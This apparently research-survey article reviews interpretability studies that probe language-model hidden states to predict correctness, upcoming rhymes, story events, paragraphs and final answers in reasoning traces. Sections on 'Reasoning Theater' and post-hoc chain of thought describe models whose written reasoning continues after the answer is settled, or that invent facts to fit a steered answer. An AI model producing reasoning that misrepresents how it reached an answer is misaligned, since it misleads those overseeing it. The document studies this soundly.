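Correctness is the most useful property of an answer to predict, because a warning could then come before the model answers. Experiments from September 2025 trained linear probes on the hidden state after general trivia questions, using three open model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The resulting direction also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence or methods that use no hidden states. It also tracked how often models answered "I don't know".

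The direction worked poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning. This may be because a model has often retrieved a fact, or failed to, by the end of the question, whereas the result of a calculation can depend on steps the model has not yet written.

A probe may predict whether a model will answer correctly just by detecting hard questions. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. Both models read the same question, but the labels always record whether the first model answered correctly. If the first model's states contain private information about its own success, a probe on them should do better than a probe on the other model's states.

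On complete test sets, the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B showed little sign of private information. On mathematics, probes on another model's states did as well as probes on the answering model's own states for all three models. On factual questions, they did as well for only two of the three.

However, the models' similarity could hide a real difference. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If a probe on Llama's states predicted Llama's own successes perfectly but contained no information about Qwen, it would still be right about Qwen on about 80% of the factual questions and wrong on the rest.

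Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only where the two models differed. On factual questions, the probes on a model's own states now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that each model retrieves facts from its own memory. On mathematics questions, the probes on a model's own states still had no advantage.

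The factual result is evidence of some private information, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. If the other model's states also reflect that model's own success, this signal favors the wrong prediction on every question in the restricted test. Part of the 5% may therefore come from the signal's effect on the outside probe rather than from information available only to the inside probe. All the probes also had much lower AUROCs on these questions than on the full sets.

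### Why a state can predict text that the model has not planned

The hidden state at the end of a prompt can't contain more information about the response than the prompt does, although a linear probe may read that information more easily from the hidden state. For example, a request for a limerick about a cat suggests that the response will have five lines and mention a cat. A probe that detects the request can predict both features, even if the model has planned nothing beyond the first word.

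The hidden state may also contain information about later text because the same information helps predict the next token. Suppose a model is about to begin a story with the words "In the dark forest". The features that make this opening likely also make a wolf more likely than a dolphin three sentences later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call such information breadcrumbs. They contrast it with pre-caching, in which the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one. Only pre-caching resembles planning, but a probe can predict later text in either case.

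Comparing a probe with a predictor that uses only the text helps with the first problem. To address the second, researchers need a case where the next token does not depend on the later token, and they then need to intervene on the hidden state. Rhyming poems come close to being such a case.

### Rhymes at the end of a line

In a rhyming couplet, the end of the first line restricts how the second line ends but barely restricts how it begins. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the upcoming rhyme inside Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

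The first experiment tested how far ahead a probe can predict in ordinary text. The models continued passages from a large text collection, and linear probes predicted the token k positions later. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At k = 8, the probes did no better in any layer than a baseline based only on token frequency. Hidden states therefore don't generally reveal the exact token eight positions ahead, at least to a linear probe trained on 1,000 passages.

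The couplet test used 1,200 poems written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ma and Rui removed the second line of each poem and had the models write a new one. A typical first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a suitable second line might end in "night". The rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than the probes on ordinary text had at the same distance. The line-break probes also did better than probes at later tokens, which were closer to the rhyme.

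This difference was clearest in large models. The largest drop in accuracy at any layer between the line break and the first token of the new line grew from 0.11 in the 1B Gemma model to 0.38 in the 27B one. In the Qwen and Llama families, this drop was clearly above zero only in the largest models, Qwen 32B and Llama 70B.

These results could occur without a plan. The line break comes directly after the first rhyming word, and information about "fright" in the hidden state there can help a probe guess "night". Ma and Rui point out that the line break may collect this information through attention without any later computation using it.

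They tested that possibility with activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one version and "fear" in the other. They copied a hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". A successful example ended with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the success rates when they copied the states of all layers at once, based on 20 samples for each of five pairs:

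| Model | Copied at the rhyming word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. The other models apparently took the rhyme from the rhyming word itself when they needed it, although a probe could also read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Steering the largest model in each family with vectors for different rhymes gave the same result.

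Copying one layer at a time located the change in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. In the early layers, only the state at the rhyming word had an effect. That effect dropped sharply around layer 30, and the effect of the state at the line break rose to a peak of 0.63 at layer 33. The peak's 95% interval is 0.48 to 0.78, and the rates for the five pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the rhyming word to the line break. Ma and Rui changed only the rhyming word's state, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Randomly chosen heads and the feed-forward steps had no effect.

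The experiment gives good evidence that Gemma 3 27B stores information at the line break that can affect how the next line ends. It doesn't show that the model has already chosen a word, because any rhyme with the other prompt's word counted as a success. The model could be storing only the sound "-ear" and choosing "appear" later. Ma and Rui also note that the state might affect the rhyme only when an experimenter inserts it, and that other kinds of writing may work differently.

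### Events in a story

Stories are a longer and less rigidly structured test. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, gave four models the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each, all 500 to 4,000 tokens long. A language model then marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the outside world, or some combination of these. In a check on 30 stories, a majority of three human readers accepted 92% of the events.

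At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the next event, the one after it, and so on. The scores are average precisions, a measure of how well a probe ranks the cases in which a label applies above the others. Always giving the same prediction scores as high as the label is common, which here means an average of 0.43 to 0.47. The comparison with text uses numerical summaries from a separate embedding model, which turned everything written so far into a vector. The last two columns give results for the next event:

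| Model | Constant prediction | Best main text-only predictor | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The probes beat constant predictions for at least four events ahead in every model, but they clearly beat both of the main text-only predictors only for the next event. Most of the longer-range signal may therefore come from what the story so far already implies. For example, a quarrel between two sisters makes a later change in their relationship likely, whether or not the hidden state encodes a planned reconciliation.

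Even for the next event, the probes' advantage depends on how good the text-only predictor is. In three of the four models, embeddings of the most recent passage did better than embeddings of the whole story, though still not as well as the probes. A stronger text-only predictor might narrow the gap further. Random sampling of the stories also limits how far ahead any probe can predict.

Jung and colleagues then used the probe for social events as a steering vector, adding it to OLMo's hidden states at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the story. At a strength of 16, in units of the normal variation along that direction, the share of social events rose by 17 percentage points. Subtracting the vector lowered the share by 24 points. At twice that strength, the share rose by 26 points or fell by 33, but the quality suffered. Of 100 stories steered towards social events, eight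 had disruptive repetition and seven contained no events.

The same method failed in Gemma, the model with the highest probe score. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, strong steering in either direction reduced the share of social events and often produced broken text. How well a probe predicts the next event is therefore a poor guide to whether steering along its direction can control the story.

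OLMo's response to steering is also weak evidence of a plan. The vector acted on every token, so it could have shifted each sentence slightly toward relationships without changing any representation of a future event. It also changed how often the other two types of event appeared. A test closer to the rhyme experiment would change the hidden state once, at the end of one event, and check whether the next event changed.

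### Decoding the next paragraph as text

All of these probes output only labels or words from a list the researcher fixed in advance. Other methods turn a hidden state into free text, which can reveal content that nobody thought to look for. But another model or decoder has to generate that text, and it may add content of its own.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) try two methods of recovering the next paragraph from Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states at a paragraph break. The first, which needs no training, copies the hidden states of all layers into a fresh run of the same model, with only a paragraph break as the prompt, and lets the model continue. The second learns a linear map from the hidden states to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which an existing text decoder called SONAR turns into a paragraph.

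To judge the results, Pochinkov and colleagues compare each decoded paragraph with the one the model originally wrote. The similarity score is the cosine between embeddings of the two texts:

| How the paragraph was produced | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| From an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| From the first five tokens of the original paragraph | 0.50 |
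| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| From the whole preceding text | 0.82 |
| Original paragraph encoded and decoded by SONAR | 0.94 |

The hidden states at the break are thus about as useful for decoding the paragraph as its first five tokens, though this doesn't mean they reveal those tokens. A decoded paragraph can match the original's subject while sharing none of its wording, so the result is compatible with the finding that probes can't predict the exact word eight tokens ahead.

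Most of the recovered information is about the subject. A language model judged that 76% of the paragraphs from the linear map were at least in a related field, compared with 4% from an empty prompt. Only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs matched the original in moderately specific details. Copying the hidden states raised that to 15%, but only 43% of those paragraphs were at least in a related field. When the model wrote new paragraphs from the full preceding text, 79% had matching details.

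The method recovered even less about whole documents. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a similar map to produce an outline of the complete response from the hidden states just after the prompt. About half of the outlines at least moderately matched the response's subject, which the prompt usually indicates anyway, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the response.

In Gemma 2 9B, information about the next paragraph also appeared late. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the decoded text's similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the paragraph break and 0.48 at the break. The model seems to hold little information about the next paragraph in an easily decodable form while it is still finishing the current one.

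Both decoders can produce details that the original hidden state did not contain. SONAR always outputs fluent text, and the linear map can learn which paragraphs usually follow which subjects, so a state that contains only "health benefits of tea" may still be decoded into a plausible sentence about antioxidants. The copied model has to keep generating text, so it may invent the rest of a paragraph from a topic and an opening word. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a powerful enough decoder could infer plans that aren't there. Their comparisons do not include an equally simple decoder that is given a summary of the preceding text, which would help to measure this effect.

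### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a single hidden state in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state h and writes a description of a few short passages. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. If ĥ is its attempt and h̄ is the average hidden state, the quality of the reconstruction is

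share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and always predicting the average gives 0. Both copies first learn from summaries of text written by another model. The verbalizer then receives a higher reward when the reconstructor's output is closer to h. For three Claude models, the trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the descriptions of its hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this mattered, the researchers edited a description so that the rabbit became a mouse, the carrots became cheese and "habit" became "house". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference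 between the two results to the model's hidden state at the line break.

When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole hidden state with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, in a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme.

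This is better evidence than a description alone, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. The researchers ran a second test in which the edit did not name the output. In a prompt that rewarded even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model produce more odd numbers. This supports a causal link between descriptions and behaviour, but the description concerned a rule in the prompt, not text the model had planned.

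The descriptions also contain invented claims, such as quotations of earlier lines in the carrot poem that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against the input text and found that claims about its general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking single claims.

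None of these checks can confirm a claim about a plan, because the input text does not contain the plan. The verbalizer is a language model, so it may infer more than the hidden state holds. For example, it could infer "rabbit" from a state that encoded only a couplet, a carrot and the sound of "grab it".

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify a hidden state well enough to reconstruct it and still be wrong about what the state does. In the carrot example, the description "the model plans to write 'rabbit'" might lead the reconstructor to the right vector only because such states occur in poems about rabbits. The reward would then be high even if the model had no plan.

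Another objection is that the verbalizer may ignore most of the hidden state's content and just guess the text around it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with three versions of the same base model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three received identical text, but a verbalizer trained on the base model gave a different answer for each, so its descriptions must draw on the model's internal state as well as the text. But the models were trained not to write the secret word, so the test shows little about planned text.

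Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, examined how the descriptions change with training, using Qwen3 8B. One test comes close to testing for unwritten reasoning. The model had to answer mathematics problems immediately with a number, and a judge checked whether the description at the last token before the answer named a suitable technique. Scores improved early in training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. The judge accepted any technique that was plausible for the problem and the model's answer, so a verbalizer could also score well by recognising the type of problem.

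The decline can happen because the training reward does not depend on how useful a description is. For example, repeating the input word for word could allow good reconstruction but would reveal nothing about the model's computation. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding statements a judge could verify in a short final stage of training. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the reward doesn't directly teach the verbalizer to report plans accurately.

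Bazzani and Mossing found no such improvement in a test of how the model would have answered a different prompt. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and a judge used the description to decide whether the mark had caused the model's error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. They suggest that the hidden states may contain little information about how the model would have answered without the mark.

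## Reading the final answer from the hidden states of a reasoning trace

Many language models now write a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Researchers who probe these reasoning traces mostly use questions with fixed options. The model reasons and then picks an option, and a probe learns to predict that choice from the hidden states at each step. The probe is therefore still trained on multiple-choice labels, even though the text is long.

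If the probe predicts the final answer early in the trace, the model's answer may already be fixed at that point, making the rest of the reasoning unnecessary. But the probe could also succeed because the question is easy, the model is about to write that option's name, or the trace has already stated the answer.

### Early answers to easy questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

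- An attention probe reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far and predicts A, B, C or D.
- Forced answering cuts the trace off and makes the same model choose an option immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the unfinished trace and reports which option, if any, the reasoning has settled on.

The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and tested them on other MMLU questions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually for all three methods.

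Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were still deliberating, although its hidden states already give away a confident answer. They measure this by comparing how quickly two accuracies rise over the trace:

performativity = | average slope of the probe's accuracy − average slope of the monitor's accuracy |

| Model and dataset | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
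|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A curve's average slope depends only on where it starts and ends. So if the probe and the monitor end up equally accurate, the measure mostly reflects how far ahead the probe was at the start.

That lead doesn't mean the hidden states contained more information than the text. The monitor could decline to name an option, and the researchers wrote its instructions to discourage it from solving the question itself. A second model that answered an easy MMLU question would often match R1's choice without reading any reasoning. Forced answering gives better evidence that the later reasoning was unnecessary, because R1 usually gave the same answer when cut off early.

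The results also depend on the kind of probe. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance at every layer and position. An attention probe can combine evidence from many tokens, so its success doesn't show that any one hidden state contains the answer.

Even on MMLU, some of the traces reflected genuine reasoning. The probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of 522 R1 traces. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation were less common in these traces (2.0% of steps) than in the others (4.5%). Whether such steps came before or after a change in the probe's prediction varied between models and datasets.

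Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found an even sharper contrast between tasks. They trained small non-linear probes to predict the final answer from single hidden states on 12 tasks. One task, Parity, asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, and the models counted through the list in their reasoning. Just before the last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. Just after it, the probability was 0.97 for a 7B model trained on these tasks and 0.94 for Qwen3 32B. The prompt contained the whole list and so determined the answer from the start, but the probes could not predict it until the model had finished counting.

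On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the probes did find an early signal. It was less accurate than the answers Qwen3 32B gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe it as a rough impression of the answer. They could still use it to skip the reasoning whenever the probe was confident, which was on 16% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

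### Answers decoded before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any reasoning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four two-option tasks. The options were randomly assigned to A and B, and the probes predicted the meaning of the chosen option (such as "plausible" or "implausible") instead of its letter. This matters because a model can bind an option to its letter separately from choosing it.

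The results for Gemma 2 9B show how the probe's success depends on the task:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. Its AUROC there was 0.69 to 0.78 in the other four models.

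Cox and colleagues then used the probe's direction as a steering vector, adding it at every token the model generated. This often reversed the final answer, and did so more often than adding a perpendicular vector of the same length. At high strengths, perpendicular vectors reversed up to about 50% of answers, the rate expected from random guessing between two options.

Some steered traces contained invented facts that fit the new answer. In one, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then called an implausible sports sentence plausible. Other traces contained true premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

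These reversals don't prove that the direction holds a decision made before the reasoning. The vector also acted on the tokens that name the final answer, so it could have favoured one option directly. That would produce traces with true premises and the wrong conclusion. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase. In a test on one reasoning model, they could decode the answer to some extent but had little success changing it.

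Another of their tests shows that an answer can still change even when it is easy to decode. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so most answers did not depend on the reasoning. But misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, although the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

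### The next candidate and the final answer

While reasoning, a model often names candidate answers that it later rejects. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe for the final answer could therefore be detecting the next name instead, and the two are the same whenever the model is about to write its final answer.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates these signals by fitting two probes at the same token. One predicts M, the next candidate the model will name, and the other predicts F, its final answer. For example, if a model choosing among Ana, Ben and Cleo will eventually answer Cleo, but is about to write "Ben" while ruling him out, then M is Ben and F is Cleo.

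Their main test uses DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the prompt and in the same role, so that surface cues don't reveal the answer. The models wrote their reasoning as ordinary text, with their built-in thinking mode off. The researchers kept the traces that named a wrong candidate before the right one and ended in the right answer. They read the hidden state at the token just before the trace first named a wrong candidate.

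With K candidates, guessing F succeeds with probability 1/K. M is never the right answer at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would predict M with probability 1/(K − 1). The emission gap subtracts these baselines, averaged over the puzzles:

emission gap = [accuracy on M − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on F − 1/K]

A positive gap means that the next mention is easier to decode than the final answer, and a negative gap means the reverse. For Qwen3.5-4B, the calculation is

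(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

| Model and task | Next mention (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.51 |

Each figure is a median of three training runs, so the gaps may not exactly match the other numbers in their row. The last row is weaker evidence because it includes positions after the answer first appeared in the trace. Only 61 logical deduction problems had an earlier position.

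The probe could read the final answer in DecisionDepth traces only close to where the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 0.18, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 0.39 four tokens before the mention and 0.86 one token before, then fell back to 0.39 two tokens after. Someone who probed only the token before that mention would find a strong signal and might mistake it for a decision.

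A weak probe could also explain the low scores for F. To test this, the researchers added a numerical representation of the right answer to the hidden states and retrained the probe. Its accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.98 at full strength and to 0.32 at a tenth of that strength. The probe could detect even a fairly faint signal of this kind, but the model might represent its answer in some other form. The large gap appeared in every layer tested from layer 20 of 32 onwards, not just in the last layer, where the hidden state must determine the next token. At layer 16, the probes could decode neither target.

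### A case where the final answer dominates

Han, Kim and Jeon also report a counterexample. Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its thinking mode on, and attention probes read the whole trace up to each position. F was the letter of the model's final answer, right or wrong. M was the first option letter in the 64 tokens after that position. The researchers used every position where M and F differed, on 467 questions.

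At layer 22, the probe for F beat always guessing the most common letter by 0.63, while the probe for M beat it by only 0.23. The difference was almost the same at layer 31. The final answer was readable before the trace had mentioned any option letter, with a lead of 0.40 over the same baseline.

The probe also tracked the model's choice rather than the correct answer. On the 102 questions the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. A probe like this could help predict what a model will answer, but it would be no use for detecting errors.

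Interpreting the size of the difference between M and F requires caution, because F stays the same throughout a trace while M keeps changing, which makes F easier for a probe to predict. Even a predictor that always gave the best single letter for each question would be right about M only 58% of the time.

The two experiments differ in model, task, thinking mode, reading position and type of probe, so we can't tell from them why the result reversed. Han, Kim and Jeon tried to find out by testing Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both DecisionDepth and MMLU with a single procedure. The attempt failed on DecisionDepth, where the probes for the next mention did not train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, training error fell for only 2 of 12 such probes. The researchers did not establish the cause, and they stress that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent.

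In the MMLU half of the comparison, Qwen3.5-4B's final answer was again easier to read than the next mention, by 0.36 at layer 19, but the researchers had changed the rules for accepting this result after an early check failed. If the result holds, the same model gives opposite results in the two settings, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. A likely reason, untested because the comparison failed, is that a model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question straight away but has to work out the answer to a DecisionDepth puzzle.

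Natural questions bring another difficulty because models tend to discuss the options in order, so B often follows A. When the researchers tested a distilled 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 on lettered MMLU questions, even a probe trained on shuffled labels predicted the next letter with an accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.33 for guessing. They therefore did not count this test as support for their main result. A fair baseline for M on such questions has to account for the usual order of discussion.

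### How the reading position changes the conclusion

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) probed Qwen3-8B at several points in the same traces. The model read part of a group conversation and reasoned about whether to speak or stay silent, so the probes' target was a choice between two actions instead of a lettered option.

| Where the probe reads | AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 0.66 |
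| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |
| Words of the conversation only, no probe | 0.63 |

For the first three-quarters of the trace, the hidden states predicted the decision about as well as the words of the conversation did. By the end, they predicted it almost perfectly, so a study's result would depend on where it probed the trace. Four reading points and 196 examples are too few to show where in the last quarter the change occurs.

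The high score at the end also has two possible explanations. The model may have reached its decision there, or the probe may be reading a conclusion already written in the trace. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end of a trace can recover the written explanation instead of the computation behind it.

Training can change how early a probe can read the decision. When the same model was fine-tuned to give its decision without reasoning, a probe on the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.997. The text also affects transfer, even when the task stays the same. A probe trained on three-line versions of the conversations was near chance on the full conversations.

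A probe can even do well by learning positions alone. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether a hidden state copied from a reasoning trace will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe that detected only how far along a token was would beat guessing. The work uses two controls, both modelled on Hewitt and Liang's random labels:

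- The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps the success rate of each position but breaks the link between a state and its own label.

The real probe's mean AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.62 and 0.55 for the two controls. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar, at 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53. Position therefore explains only a small part of what the probes detect. The same controls would work for probes that predict the model's final option, which these did not. They would not rule out that such a probe detects the next candidate mentioned instead of the final option, since the next candidate can differ between two traces at the same position.

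The set of traces changes with position as well, because traces on easy questions tend to end sooner. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem, using half easy and half hard problems. The average AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning and declined later. But of the 1,500 traces available at the fourth token, only 566 reached the 512th, and most of those were on hard problems. David attributes the decline to this selection, since the probes' accuracy stayed nearly constant within each level of difficulty.

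Difficulty also explains much of the probe's early success. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only each problem's group would have an AUROC of 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. The probe therefore detected more than the two-way split, but it could still have been detecting finer differences in difficulty. The model also had to stop after 512 tokens, so some wrong answers were probably just unfinished, and the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be short.

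### Changing the trace or the hidden state

One way to test whether a model has settled on an answer is to remove or damage the rest of its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) cuts traces off after each sentence and forces an answer. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. The paper excludes questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

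Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This model reached the boundary after 43% to 68% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, while Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23%. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

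They tested this on GPT-OSS 20B by changing some of the numbers in its reasoning about competition mathematics problems:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers changed text before the boundary, they removed later text that might have helped the model recover. When they changed text after it, they left all the earlier reasoning intact, yet changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers. A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, although it might have caught a mistake in another trace.

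Their probes predict whether the model has no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. This target does not depend on a list of options, so the method also works on open-ended problems. Probes trained on mathematics could be used to decide when to stop the reasoning on other tasks, including logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Stopping early cut reasoning tokens by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The probes were less precise at detecting when the model committed to an answer, and found the exact sentence in at most 27% of traces.

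Cutting off a trace can itself disturb the model. Mendi and Bent found that removing part of the reasoning changed many decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Some of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards the originals, so the reasoning's content had some influence too.

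Interventions on hidden states are harder to interpret. In an exploratory test on DecisionDepth, Han, Kim and Jeon replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with one from just before another candidate's name in the same trace. The model named the second candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. So the model could name a different candidate without changing its final answer, though the test was not designed to rule out a small effect on that answer.

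They also tried to steer the model along the probe's direction. As a check, they first steered at the point where the model writes its answer, where steering should be most likely to work. This changed none of 400 answers, so the failure of steering elsewhere is not evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* builds a separate direction for each question from states that had produced the right answer when copied. Turning the last hidden state of a no-reasoning prompt towards this direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it achieved with reasoning. Averaging the directions over a whole task brought no improvement. Choosing the states for each question requires the answer key, and with about 185 labelled states per question and often only two or three options, some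 states could produce the right answer by luck. The result shows that changing one hidden state can lead the model to the right answer, but not that the model had chosen that answer while reasoning.

### When a probe supports "the model has decided"

Saying that a model has decided at token t can mean that its final answer would stay the same however the reasoning continued. Researchers can test this without a probe by having the model finish the same partial trace many times, as Bachmann and colleagues did for correctness, and counting how often it chooses each option. If it almost always chooses the same option, the answer is settled in this sense. A probe's confidence at token t can count as evidence of a settled answer if it matches these frequencies on new questions.

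Saying that the hidden state contains the decision is a stronger claim, and several other explanations have to be ruled out first:

| Other explanation for the probe's result | Control |
|---|---|
| The question makes the answer easy to guess | A text-only predictor that is free to solve the question |
| The model is about to name the option | A second probe for the next mention, tested where it differs from the final answer |
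| The trace has already stated the answer | Only positions before the answer's first mention |
| The probe has learned the token's position | Labels shuffled within each position |
| Traces on easy questions have already ended | The same traces at every position |
| The probe finds nothing because it is weak or badly trained | A planted signal and a check that training error falls |

Early readings on MMLU come closest to meeting these conditions. In R1, forced answers agree with the probe early in the trace. In Qwen3-8B, the final answer is readable before any option letter appears, even when the next letter to appear differs from the final answer. These results support the claim that, on questions a model can answer mostly from memory, its likely choice is available early in the trace. Much of the signal may still come from the question alone, and neither experiment shows that the model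 uses the information the probe reads.

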